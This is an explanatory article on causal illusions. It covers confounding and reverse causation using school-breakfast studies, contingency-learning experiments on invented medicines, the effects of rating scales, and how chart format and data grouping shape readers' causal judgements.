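# Causal illusions: how people mistake correlation for causation, and whether warnings help

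## What is a causal illusion, and when is it a mistake to infer a cause?

A causal illusion is the belief that one thing causes another when the available evidence does not support that belief. The evidence may show only that the two things occur together, or it may show no connection. People with a causal illusion may take a useless pill or pay for a school programme that does nothing.

Students who eat breakfast more often tend to have higher grades. Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* that many people would conclude from this that a before-school breakfast programme would raise grades. In a small pilot survey, they asked 21 people to rate the plausibility of statements from 0 to 100. The statement that students who eat breakfast more often tend to have a higher grade point average scored 84, and the statement that students would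 have a higher average if they ate breakfast more often scored 78. The raters found the two statements almost equally believable, although the first describes a correlation and the second claims a causal effect.

The pattern turns up in real data. Adolphus, Lawton and Dye (2019), in *Associations Between Habitual School-Day Breakfast Consumption Frequency and Academic Performance*, asked 294 British students aged 16 to 18 for a diary of the past week's breakfasts and for their GCSE grades (GCSEs are the national exams that most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 15 or 16). Students who ate breakfast on one school day or none scored about 10 points lower on their best eight exams than students who ate it on four or five. One grade in one subject is worth 6 points, so the gap is a little under two grades in total across the eight exams. The gap remained after the researchers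 adjusted for sex, age, ethnicity, body mass and parents' education.

### Correlation and causation

A correlation is a tendency of two quantities to vary together. Statisticians usually measure it with the coefficient r, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1 all the data points lie on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line tendency. Calculating r requires only the paired numbers, and the order of the two quantities doesn't matter, so the correlation of breakfast with grades equals the correlation of grades with breakfast.

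Causation has a direction. X causes Y if changing X, with nothing else altered directly, would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat a cause as something one could use to change its effect. Older versions gave human action a central role, while newer ones, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's, need only an intervention, a change to X that comes from outside the system.

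The word "directly" matters, because an indirect cause is still a cause. Xiong and colleagues discuss a BBC chart showing that crime in London rises with temperature. They argue that heat may not cause crime, because warm weather brings more people outdoors, and if the number of people outdoors stayed constant, cooler weather would probably not lower crime. But if heat brings more people outdoors and that leads to more crime, then heat does cause crime, indirectly. Holding the number of people outdoors constant just removes that effect. Xiong and colleagues are right that the chart alone cannot establish any of this.

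### How a correlation arises without X causing Y

Breakfast and grades could correlate even if breakfast did nothing for grades. The most familiar reason is a confounder, a third factor that influences both. Family circumstances are an obvious candidate. In *Skipping breakfast among 8-9 year old children*, a study of 2,280 Australian children, Smith, Blizzard and colleagues (2017) found that 18% of those in one-parent homes skipped breakfast on at least one of three days, compared with 10% in two-parent homes. A family's income and education also predict how well its children do at school.

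In this invented example, a confounder produces the whole difference in grades between students who eat breakfast and those who skip it. A school has 100 organized and 100 disorganized students. Eighty of the organized students eat breakfast, and 80 of the disorganized students skip it. Organized students also study more steadily, so 70% of them get high grades, against 30% of the disorganized. Breakfast has no effect on anyone's grades, yet 62% of the students who eat it get high grades, against 38% of those who skip it.

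| Students with high grades (invented data) | Eat breakfast | Skip breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Organized | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Disorganized | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 62 of 100 (62%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Overall, breakfast eaters are 24 percentage points more likely to get high grades, a correlation of r = 0.24 if yes is coded as 1 and no as 0. The gap disappears when organized and disorganized students are looked at separately. Breakfast eaters are 60 points more likely to be organized, and organized students are 40 points more likely to get high grades, which together produce the 24-point gap (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. A head teacher who mistook the raw gap for an effect of breakfast would expect free breakfasts to raise the number of high achievers among the 100 skippers from 38 to 62, but it would stay at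 38.

Splitting students up like this only works for confounders that someone has thought of and measured. Adolphus and colleagues had no measure of how organized a student was. Smith and colleagues had good data on families, but even after they adjusted for family circumstances, teachers were 18% more likely to place breakfast skippers in a lower reading band two years after the survey. On national standardized tests, though, skippers and non-skippers differed by less than 3%, and only one of the five tests, numeracy, showed a statistically significant gap. Smith and colleagues conclude that the teachers' lower ratings most likely reflect confounding, which would mean their adjustments had not removed it.

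Reverse causation means that Y causes X. A student who does well may look forward to school and get up in time to eat, while one who is failing may stay in bed until the last minute. Reverse causation could explain the British result, because the diaries covered the week up to the survey and the students had sat their exams before that. Those breakfasts cannot have caused those grades. Adolphus and colleagues treat the diary as a sign of long-standing habit, which is reasonable, but a habit that formed after the results came out would produce the same diary entries.

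The way cases are selected can also create or hide a correlation. Suppose a school newsletter profiles only students who attend the breakfast club or win a prize. Every profiled student who skips the club has won a prize, so skipping the club is correlated with winning a prize among those students, whether or not it is in the school as a whole. In the Australian study, only 2,280 of the 4,331 eligible children had enough data for the main analysis. Leaving out the rest probably weakened the correlation, because they were more likely to have skipped breakfast on the day of the interview (6.7% against 2.8%) and had lower test scores. Smith and colleagues reweighted the data to compensate, as far as the recorded characteristics allowed.

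Correlations can also arise by chance, especially in small samples or when someone makes many comparisons. Someone who tests 20 independent pairs of unrelated quantities, using the usual threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation.

### Why a randomized experiment is different

In a randomized experiment, the researcher assigns the supposed cause at random. Suppose the invented school tosses a coin for each student and gives breakfast only to those who get heads. The toss doesn't depend on who is organized, so each group of about 100 will have roughly 50 organized and 50 disorganized students. About 35 of the organized students and 15 of the disorganized ones will get high grades, or about 50 in each group. The gap disappears because breakfast has no effect on grades in this example.

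A real coin won't split the students perfectly. If one group got 54 organized students and the other 46, chance alone would produce a gap of about 3 points. But statisticians can calculate how large such chance gaps tend to be, and the gaps shrink as the groups grow. The coin's great advantage is that it treats every confounder the same way, including those nobody has thought of. It also rules out reverse causation, since grades cannot influence a coin.

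In *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, Hernán and Robins (2020) go directly from the difference between causation and association to randomized experiments. In UC Davis' *Chapter 2*, a set of course notes on the book, Zeus flips a coin for each of 20 relatives to decide who gets a heart transplant. The coin flips produce exchangeability, which means the expected result would have been the same if the two groups had swapped places.

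The US Department of Agriculture ran a randomized experiment on school breakfasts in 153 schools between 1999 and 2003. It sorted the schools into matched pairs (occasionally threes) and drew lots within each group to decide which would offer free breakfast to every student. The rest kept the standard scheme, which subsidized breakfast only for poorer families. Schanzenbach and Zaki (2014) reanalysed the data in *Expanding the School Breakfast Program*. The two sets of schools were much alike at the start, and there was little evidence of better achievement afterwards. This does not quite settle whether eating breakfast helps, because many of the children who ate at school would otherwise have eaten at home. The experiment tested the effect of offering free breakfast, which is the decision a school has to make.

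*Magic Breakfast* (Crawford, Edwards and colleagues, 2016) reported a randomized trial of free breakfast clubs across 106 English schools. The lead evaluator later found that the allocation had not been properly random, because a mistake in the code had put too many schools from London and other cities into the breakfast group. London primary schools were already better than others at improving their pupils' results, so location was a confounder. When the revised 2019 report took location and schools' earlier results into account, the estimated gain for 10- and 11-year-olds fell from one or two months' extra progress, which had never been statistically significant, to none. The estimated gain for 6- and 7-year-olds remained about two months, but with a lower rating for the security of the evidence.

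### Two mistakes with one name

Researchers use "causal illusion" and "illusion of causality" for two different mistakes. Xiong and colleagues mean inferring causation from a real correlation. For example, students who eat breakfast do have better grades, but the reader mistakenly concludes that breakfast is the reason.

Psychologists who study learning usually use "causal illusion" to mean seeing a causal link where the data contain none. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the belief that unrelated events are causally connected, and gives the example of a pill. Of 100 patients who take it, 80 recover, and of 100 who don't, 80 also recover. People who see such cases one at a time often judge that the pill works at least a little. *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes* (2018) likewise defines the illusion by a supposed cause and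 effect that are "perfectly uncorrelated" in the information people receive.

These mistakes need different corrections. Anyone can correct the one about the pill from the figures, by calculating the two recovery rates and subtracting one from the other (psychologists call the result the contingency, or ΔP). Subtraction can't correct the mistake about breakfast, because the figures leave out who eats breakfast and why. In the invented school it gives a difference of 24 points, though breakfast has no effect there. A warning that correlation is not causation doesn't apply to the pill, because there is no correlation.

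Equal recovery rates with and without the pill are evidence that it doesn't work only if the two groups of patients were otherwise comparable. If sicker patients took the pill, the same result would point to a real benefit.

Specialists can also mistake correlation for causation. The 2025 paper *Reducing the causal illusion* states that the illusion has negative consequences "because it is associated with" mistaken beliefs, prejudices and social stereotypes. But the association might just as well exist because prejudice makes people more prone to the illusion.

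### Correlation is still some evidence

A correlation can still be evidence of a cause. According to a principle that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, a correlation between A and B indicates that A causes B, that B causes A, or that the two have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* cautions that this does not appear to hold universally, and that philosophers disagree about when it does, but the principle is useful as a rough guide. Someone who learns that A and B are correlated has reason to think it less likely that the two are causally unrelated, and so a bit more likely that A causes B. How much more likely depends on that person's prior beliefs.

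The mistake is believing more than the evidence warrants, even if the belief turns out to be true. Believing in a cause after seeing a correlation is not a mistake if other evidence supports it. In the pilot survey by Xiong and colleagues, the claim that smoking more would raise people's risk of lung cancer scored 91, slightly above the merely correlational version at 88. Those raters had good grounds from elsewhere for believing the causal claim. For years the tobacco industry made the opposite error, which suited its interests, by dismissing the evidence on smoking and cancer as mere correlation.

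Researchers can now infer causes without a randomized experiment if they make extra assumptions. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), textbooks as recently as the 1990s typically offered little on causal inference beyond telling readers not to confuse correlation and causation. In *Impact of school breakfast programmes in primary schools in England*, Holford and Rabe (2026) compared schools that adopted free breakfast early with schools that adopted it later, assuming that without the scheme both groups' results would have followed the same trend. They estimated that offering breakfast gave pupils about one extra week of progress in reading and maths by age 11. So a person who saw that breakfast eaters get better grades, and felt sure that a breakfast programme would raise grades, was probably right about the direction. But the correlation didn't justify their certainty, and they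 couldn't have worked out from it that the gain would be about a week.

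## How do experiments measure a causal illusion?

Researchers can be sure that a causal belief is wrong only if they know the right answer, and the simplest way to know it is to invent the data. Psychologists therefore make up a medicine and some patients, show people the patients, and ask how well the medicine works.

### The contingency-learning task

Psychologists call this procedure a contingency-learning task. Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, ran a typical version online. Participants imagined they were doctors specializing in new illnesses. For each patient, they saw a picture of an unwell person for two seconds. Two more pictures, shown for three seconds each, then showed whether the person received the medicine and whether they recovered. After 40 patients, participants rated the medicine on a slider from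 0 (not effective at all) to 100 (perfectly effective). The slider had no handle until they clicked on it, so its starting position couldn't sway them.

Every patient falls into one of four cells, which researchers label a, b, c and d. Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, used these numbers for 32 invented patients with headaches:

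| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | a = 18 | b = 6 |
| Did not take it | c = 6 | d = 2 |

In terms of these cells, the contingency is:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Of the 24 patients who took the medicine, 18 recovered, and so did 6 of the 8 who did not take it, so ΔP = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The medicine made no difference, so the correct rating is 0. People who saw the patients one at a time gave it an average rating of 59.

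*Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with 48 patients in the same proportions. Only 3% of participants rated the medicine at 0, and 87% rated it at 50 or more.

An average rating can combine people who reasoned very differently, though. In a second study, Barreiro and colleagues showed 390 people the headache numbers in a table and asked them to explain their ratings in their own words. Of the 344 whose explanations could be classified, 34% considered only the patients who took the medicine, and they rated it 72 on average. Another 21% looked at both groups without comparing recovery rates, and their average rating was 66. The remaining 45% compared the two rates and gave an average rating of 24, with nearly two in five of them answering exactly 0.

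Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2015), in *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, tested whether people simply give high ratings to everything. They had 64 psychology students judge two medicines for two invented diseases. With one medicine, 75% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. With the other, 75% recovered if they took it and 12.5% if they did not, a ΔP of 0.625. The students gave the useless medicine an average rating of 54 and the effective one 70. They could tell the two apart, but they rated the useless medicine more than three-quarters as high as one that made recovery six times as likely.

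These students also chose which patients to treat, and they gave the useless medicine to 72% of them. In this active version of the task, participants who treat more patients see fewer untreated ones, and someone who treats all 40 never finds out how many would have recovered anyway. Advice can also affect whom participants treat. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, the recovery rate was 70% with or without treatment. Participants gave the useless treatment to 78% of the patients whom an AI system had classified as highly sensitive, and to 37% of those it had classified as less sensitive.

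The active version is closer to ordinary life, where people decide for themselves when to take a remedy, but it gives the experimenter less control. In the last stage of a study by García-Arch and colleagues, 36 of 48 patients recovered, in random order, whatever the participant did. The patients a participant chose to treat could by chance have recovered more or less often than the others, so the ΔP that participant saw may not have been exactly 0. When the experimenter decides who gets the medicine, every participant can see the same table.

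### Common outcomes and common causes

Ratings of the medicine rise when the outcome is common, although the outcome's frequency has no bearing on whether the medicine works. Psychologists call this the outcome density effect. Ratings also rise when the supposed cause is common, which is called the cause density effect. Shankar and colleagues measured both effects in the same 85 people, in sessions at least three days apart. In all four sets of 40 patients, the outcome was equally likely with or without the medicine (ΔP = 0).

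| What the researchers varied | Patients who took the medicine | Recovery rate, with or without it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rare | 20 of 40 | 20% | 18.6 |
| Outcome common | 20 of 40 | 80% | 43.7 |
| Cause rare | 8 of 40 | 50% | 31.3 |
| Cause common | 32 of 40 | 50% | 43.5 |

Making recovery common more than doubled the rating. Making the medicine common raised it by 12 points, about half as much, and the effect was less dependable. It was 19 points among people who did that part of the experiment in their first session, but only 6 points, which could have been chance, among those who did it second. In two follow-up experiments with 96 and 97 people, Shankar and colleagues found similar average gaps of 25 points for outcome density and 13 for cause density. Whether participants learned first about the medicine or first about the recovery made little or no difference.

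Matute and colleagues point out that the outcome density effect makes useless remedies especially likely to seem effective for some complaints. Back pain, for instance, often goes away by itself, and many Americans prefer to treat it with alternative medicine. The experiments show how such a preference could arise, but not that it did arise this way.

Real patients rarely go straight from ill to well, so Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world*, gave each patient an improvement score from 0 to 100. Their medicine, Cloveritol, had no effect on the scores. In one experiment, 56 people rated it on a scale from −100 (worsens recovery) to +100 (improves recovery). The average rating was 34 when most scores were high and 17 when most were low.

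Chow and colleagues also asked people how much improvement they would expect with Cloveritol and with no treatment. Participants expected more with Cloveritol (57 points against 45), but this gap was not reliably wider among those who had seen mostly high scores. A first experiment with 112 people gave the same result. Outcome density changed how effective people said the medicine was, but it did not clearly change the benefit they predicted. An experimenter who asked only for predictions could have concluded that there was no density effect.

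### Is a positive rating always a mistake?

The psychologist Peter Lovibond and his colleagues have objected that these experiments rarely explain why some patients got the medicine and others did not. Participants may suppose that doctors gave it to the sickest patients, in which case a high rating, such as 50, would be reasonable.

Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, tested this with 260 people. Half watched a coin toss decide whether each patient got the medicine, and the other half heard nothing about how the patients were chosen. Three-quarters of the patients recovered whether or not they got the medicine. The average rating was 54.5 with the coin and 52.5 without it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 260 new people, but explained to the coin group why scientists assign patients at random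 and let people continue only if they picked the reason from a list. The ratings were 50.5 with the coin and 48.0 without it.

Vague instructions therefore don't explain the high ratings. But the objection is still partly valid. In the first of these experiments, 58% of participants said that treated patients had recovered both because of the medicine and for the same reason as the untreated ones, usually that the illness had run its course. As the researchers accept, some people may think the two causes work together, with a strong immune system boosting the medicine, for example, and the coin doesn't correct that idea.

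Some participants misunderstand the question. In the study with written explanations, a few people noticed that the two recovery rates were equal and still gave a high rating. Their ratings were wrong but did not reflect a causal illusion, because their comments suggested that they thought they should report the recovery rate among patients who took the medicine, which was 75%.

Asking people for ratings can change the ratings they give. García-Arch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw 288 patients in six blocks. Those who gave ratings after every block lowered them slightly, while those who gave ratings only at the end answered much as the others had after the first 48 patients. The repeated questions probably had this effect because the researchers also asked how many patients out of 100 would recover with and without the medicine, which drew attention to the comparison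 needed to judge whether it works.

The average decline came from a minority of participants. In a later study, García-Arch and colleagues had 300 people in the UK rate the medicine after each of three blocks, and used a computer program to group them by how their ratings developed. The ratings of 77% stayed high, while the other 23% gave lower ratings at first and then lowered them further. The groups' ratings were expected to differ because the program sorted people by them. Their choices in the last stage, when participants decided whom to treat, are better evidence that the groups differ. People with steady ratings gave the medicine to 71% of patients, and the others gave it to 40%.

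### One-sided and two-sided scales

Most of these experiments use a scale from 0 ("no effect") to 100 ("very effective"). The correct answer is 0, so participants can only err by rating too high. If a tenth of them do so and the rest answer correctly, the average is still above 0. Random answers would average 50, which looks like a strong illusion.

Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, measured how much the choice of rating scale affects the result. They avoided a story about a medicine, since it may lead people to expect a cure. Participants watched a machine with a light that was sometimes on and sometimes off, and saw whether Mr X got an electric shock. One group rated the light on a scale from "has no effect on shock" to "definitely causes shock". The other group's scale ran from "definitely prevents shock" (−100)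 to "definitely causes shock" (+100), with "has no effect on shock" in the middle.

In the first experiment, 119 people saw 32 cases, with the light and the shock in the same proportions as for the headache patients. In the second, 239 people saw 32 cases divided equally among light and shock together, light alone, shock alone, and neither.

| Average rating when ΔP = 0 | One-sided scale | Two-sided scale |
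|---|---|---|
| Light and shock common (75% each) | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| Light and shock each present half the time | 43.0 | 17.0 |

The one-sided scale added 17 points in the first experiment and 26 in the second, where it made the illusion look two and a half times as large. Cutting off the negative answers probably explains only part of this. If the two-sided ratings in the second experiment had a bell-shaped spread, turning every negative rating into a 0 would lift the average from 17 to about 25, well short of the one-sided group's 43. Ng and colleagues note that people also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. The question's wording may matter too, because the one-sided group rated to what extent the light "causes" shock, while the other group rated to what extent it causes or prevents shock.

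The illusion is smaller on two-sided scales, but it does not disappear. Both averages, 39 and 17, were clearly above 0, and Chow and colleagues also found their density effect on a two-sided scale. Misremembering the numbers does not fully explain the illusion. In the second experiment, participants estimated that 100 observations with the light on would bring 53 shocks, and 100 with it off would bring 47. These estimates were close to the true figure of 50 for both, yet participants still leaned towards thinking that the light caused shocks.

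But some earlier findings may depend on the scale used. Ng and colleagues mention two sets of experiments in which researchers found an illusion with a one-sided scale but none when they switched to a two-sided one. In one set, the cause and the outcome were both rare. The researchers had also changed other things, including the cover story, so the scale may not fully explain the difference.

Two-sided scales also have a drawback, because positive and negative ratings cancel out in an average. Many participants in the second light experiment gave negative ratings, which means they thought the light prevented shocks. The evidence doesn't support that belief either. Yet ratings of −40 and +40 average to zero, just as the ratings of two people with no illusion would. The average shows how far people lean towards "causes", but researchers need the individual answers to count how many people have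 a false belief.

### Judging a finished chart or sentence

A second type of experiment shows participants a chart or written description, because people usually see evidence summarized rather than one patient at a time. Participants then rate how much they agree with a statement such as "eating breakfast more often raises grades". Some researchers ask participants to write down their conclusions, then count the causal statements. Others ask whether a hidden third factor might explain the pattern.

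Barreiro and colleagues showed four groups the same 32 headache patients in different forms. The correct rating was 0 for every group. The average rating was 59 for people who saw the patients one at a time and 54 for those who saw a table of numbers, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 45 for a table of small faces and 40 for a tree diagram that divided the patients first by whether they took the medicine and then by whether they recovered.

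With real topics, the experimenter often doesn't know the correct answer. Suppose people see a chart of breakfast and grades, then rate their confidence that eating breakfast improves grades at 78 out of 100. The chart can't justify that much confidence, but they may have read about school breakfast trials or taught hungry children. A single rating mixes this earlier belief, called a causal prior, with whatever they took from the chart.

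One remedy is to measure people's prior beliefs separately. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* reports two studies using pairs of concepts from widely used data sets. People judged the causal link without a chart in one study and with a chart in the other. The difference shows how the chart changed people's belief in a causal link. It doesn't show that the change was a mistake, because a correlation is some evidence of a cause.

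Researchers can also give the same data to different groups in different forms, as Xiong and colleagues did to compare types of chart. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should have similar prior beliefs. If the groups then reach different conclusions, at least one has misjudged the evidence. Researchers can detect this mistake without knowing the truth, but they can't tell from the comparison alone which group made it or whether both did.

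Written answers avoid suggesting a cause to people, but many are unusable. Barreiro and colleagues had to set aside 46 of 390, and 45% of participants in one of the chart experiments described below wrote nothing informative.

### Causal support: a right answer for charts

Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021), in *Causal Support*, found a way to calculate how strongly people should believe in a cause after seeing a chart. They borrowed a measure from the psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum. It requires a fixed list of possible explanations, for example that a treatment prevents a disease and that it does nothing. For each explanation, the researchers work out how probable the data would be if it were true, and then compare the two:

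causal support = log [P(data if there is an effect) / P(data if there is none)] + log [P(effect) / P(no effect)]

The last term is the prior. Kale and colleagues told participants that no other explanation was possible and set the prior odds to even, which makes the term 0. The first term is harder to calculate because nobody knows in advance how strong an effect would be, so they averaged over 10,000 random guesses at the strengths involved.

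A simplified calculation shows how the measure works. Suppose that 60% of treated people stay healthy and 40% of untreated people do, so that ΔP is 0.2. If the treatment has an effect, let the two rates be any two numbers from 0 to 100%. If it has none, let both groups share a single unknown rate. Someone with 100 votes to divide between the two explanations should divide them like this:

| People, half of them treated | Healthy if treated | Healthy if untreated | Votes for an effect |
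|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 42 |
| 100 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 100 |

ΔP is the same in each row, but the evidence for an effect differs. With 20 people, a 20-point gap is so easy to get by chance that it is slight evidence against an effect, while with 1,000 people it is close to proof of one.

The same calculation, applied to the 32 headache patients, gives 29 votes to an effect. Only eight of those patients went without the medicine, too few to rule out that it helps or harms. A rating of 59 is still not justified, because the best estimate of the benefit is less than 1 percentage point. In the contingency-learning task, participants rate how large the effect is, whereas causal support measures the evidence that there is any effect at all.

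For their first experiment, Kale and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the answers of 408. Participants saw data on who had received a treatment, who had got a disease and who had a gene known to cause it. They divided 100 votes between "the treatment works" and "it doesn't". Each person judged 16 data sets covering 100 to 1,500 people, in one of five formats: a table of numbers, rows of dots, bar charts, or one of two kinds of bar chart that people could filter or regroup by clicking.

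The researchers used a slope to measure how closely the votes followed the benchmark, with a slope of 1 meaning that they matched. At a slope of 0.5, a person who should give odds of 100 to 1 gives odds of 10 to 1. The slopes were far below 1 in every format, and no chart reliably did better than the table of numbers. People who could filter their charts but didn't had a slope of about 0, which makes sense because the filter was the only way to see the evidence.

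Participants' confidence did not grow with sample size as it should have. Those who used dots or ordinary bar charts followed the benchmark more closely when the data covered few people than when it covered many. Kale and colleagues suggest that people may underestimate large numbers in a chart, or may hesitate to be certain however much data they have. If they hesitate, part of the problem is a reluctance to use the ends of a scale, which also inflates one-sided ratings, because the right answer for a large sample is often close to 100 votes or none.

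The second experiment, with 519 people, was harder. Participants divided their votes among four explanations, which differed in whether the gene caused the disease and whether it stopped the treatment from working. Kale and colleagues call the case where it did both "confounding", which is an unusual use of the word because the gene affected how well the treatment worked, not who received it. The slopes were again closer to 0 than to 1, and people again gave too little weight to large samples. Of the 284 who explained their method informatively, 79% described a sound way to judge whether the gene caused the disease, and 59% did so for whether it blocked the treatment. Only 29% mentioned sample size.

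People sometimes gave causal explanations too little support. When the data favoured neither explanation in the first experiment, people using the table, the dots and two of the three kinds of bar chart gave the treatment well under 50 votes. In the second experiment, people in every format except the table gave too few votes to the explanation with the most causal links. The contingency-learning task produces the opposite error. The reason is hard to identify because the two kinds of experiment differ in many ways, but one obvious difference is that Kale and colleagues explicitly offered people "no effect" as an explanation alongside the alternative.

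Kale and colleagues had planned to drop anyone who failed either of two attention checks in the first experiment, but that would have removed 48% of participants, so they used only the easier check and removed 26%. Any inattentive people who remained would have lowered the slopes. Jessica Hullman (2021), in *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?*, raises a deeper doubt about the benchmark she helped to build, which assumes that people choose from a complete list of explanations. She writes that if she saw data on shark attacks and ice cream sales, she isn't sure how long she would need to think before she felt she had covered all the possibilities. She also wonders how well people can turn vague beliefs into numbers that add up to 100. Until someone measures how much noise that step adds, a low slope could mean that people misread the evidence, or that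 they read it fairly well but struggled to express it in votes.

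## Do scatterplots and other charts make a correlation look causal?

The same correlation can appear as a two-bar chart, a line graph, a scatterplot or a sentence. If readers infer a cause more readily from one format than another, a designer could reduce causal illusions without changing the data. Xiong and colleagues ran three online experiments to test this, after a pilot survey of 19 pairs of quantities, such as breakfast and grades.

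### The same data in four formats

For the first experiment, the researchers generated 100 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.6. By changing the labels, they presented the same data as being about four topics: breakfast and grades, smoking and lung cancer, sports-ticket spending and fitness, and Internet Explorer use and homicide. They drew the data as a scatterplot, a line graph and a bar graph with only two bars. For breakfast and grades, one bar showed the average grade of students who often ate breakfast and the other showed the average for students who did not. A text version gave the same two averages in words.

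Each of 136 people in the US saw all four topics, each in a different format. They first wrote what they concluded and why. Then they rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a statement of the correlation and, on the next page, with a causal claim.

| Format | Average agreement with the causal claim | Trials with a written causal conclusion | Trials with a written correlational conclusion |
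|---|---|---|---|
| Bar graph (two bars) | 76.6 | 34% | 53% |
| Text | 71.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Line graph | 68.4 | 18% | 76% |
| Scatterplot | 67.3 | 21% | 69% |

People rated their agreement with the causal claim 9 points higher when they saw bars than when they saw scatterplots. They agreed almost equally with the statement of the correlation in every format, so they saw about the same relationship but were readier to call it causal when it was shown in bars. The formats differed more in the written answers, where people wrote a causal conclusion about twice as often after reading the text as after seeing a line graph or scatterplot.

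For the scatterplot, only about one written answer in five named a cause, yet the average agreement rating for the causal claim was 67. People seem willing to accept a causal claim they would not have made themselves. Some may also have rated the causal claim by comparison with the correlational statement, which always came first.

Format mattered much less than topic. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings one factor explains after setting the other factors aside, was 0.27 for the topic's plausibility, as rated in the pilot survey, and 0.03 for format. This difference is partly a result of the design. The researchers deliberately chose four topics that differed widely in plausibility, from Internet Explorer causing homicide (rated 28 out of 100 in the pilot) to smoking causing cancer (91), so plausibility could explain more of the variation than it would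 have with similarly plausible topics.

In the pilot, people who saw no data rated the plausibility of the same four causal claims at 63 on average. Average agreement in the experiment was not much higher, at 67 to 77. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and different questions, but it suggests that much of the agreement came from what people already believed. The average of 67 for scatterplots therefore doesn't mean that they produced a large illusion.

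A causal illusion can also be hard to spot in what people write. Participants mentioned a third factor in 24% to 31% of trials, with no clear difference between formats, but not always because they doubted that the link was causal. Some suggested that organized students both get good grades and get up in time for breakfast, which would make being organized a confounder. One participant, however, proposed that Internet Explorer makes people angry and that anger leads to homicide, which adds a step between cause and effect but still treats the link as causal.

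Other people rejected the data because they assumed the chart showed a cause. One wrote that the chart of sports spending and fitness did not make sense because "there is no correlation between the two", although the chart showed one. Xiong and colleagues think some participants had memorized the phrase "correlation is not causation" without understanding it. Someone like this would probably disagree with the causal claim on a rating scale and so appear free of the illusion, despite having misread the chart.

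### Grouping the data or changing the marks

A two-bar graph differs from a scatterplot in the shape of its marks and in its level of aggregation, because it reduces 100 data points to two averages. Xiong and colleagues separated these differences in their second experiment by drawing bars, lines and dots, each with the data summarized as 2, 8 or 16 group averages. They replaced the topics with letters such as X and Y, told participants that the charts showed grouped data, and kept only the 129 people who passed comprehension questions.

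| Average agreement | 2 groups | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim: dots | 87.2 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| Causal claim: lines | 94.4 | 84.9 | 54.1 |
| Causal claim: bars | 72.8 | 89.4 | 60.8 |
| Causal claim: all shapes | 84.8 | 83.0 | 63.7 |
| Correlational statement: all shapes | 92.3 | 92.3 | 69.8 |

The number of groups had a large effect (partial eta squared 0.29), while the shape of the marks had a small one (0.02). Nearly all of the drop came between 8 and 16 groups, and it was steepest for lines. With dots, the differences between the three levels of grouping could have been due to chance.

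Between 2 and 16 groups, agreement fell by 22 points for the correlational statement and 21 for the causal claim. So using fewer groups probably made the relationship look stronger, which raised the causal ratings too. In the first experiment, however, chart format changed the causal ratings but not the correlational ones. Xiong and colleagues conclude that aggregation explains why bar charts got the highest causal ratings in that experiment, but this difference makes their explanation less than obvious.

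Grouping makes a relationship look stronger because averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals. If 100 data points with a correlation of 0.6 are sorted into 16 equal groups by the horizontal variable, the group averages will have a correlation of about 0.88. With 8 groups it will be about 0.93, and with 2 groups it will be 1, because a straight line passes through any two points. If the data are about breakfast and grades, roughly 30% of students who eat breakfast more often than the median student will still have below-median grades. These students are visible in a scatterplot but not in a two-bar graph. News charts often group data this way. The BBC's chart of crime and temperature, which Xiong and colleagues redrew for their paper, has one bar for each of five temperature bands.

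Xiong and colleagues suspect that graphs with exactly two bars look especially causal because they remind people of controlled experiments. In their first experiment, two participants mentioned experiments after seeing bars, even though the researchers had said that the data came from a survey. The second experiment gives the idea little support, since bars had the lowest causal rating among the charts with two groups, and graphs with eight bars were rated 17 points higher than graphs with two.

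The third experiment, designed for 62 people, used no grouping. Each chart had two panels, one for each variable, with the same 16 items in the same order along the bottom. The researchers sorted the items by one variable, so its panel rose steadily, and readers had to judge whether the other panel rose too. The average causal rating was 55 for dots, 52 for lines and 43 for bars. For each chart type, the correlational statement was rated 4 to 5 points higher. Xiong and colleagues speculate that trends are harder to see in bars because a bar fills the space below its value and leaves the space above it empty.

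They also compare these ungrouped charts, which averaged 50 overall, with the 16-group charts from the second experiment, which they say averaged 77. But 77 is the average for all the grouped charts. The 16-group charts averaged 64, so the gap is about 14 points instead of 27. Grouping may not explain all of that gap, since a chart with two panels is harder to read.

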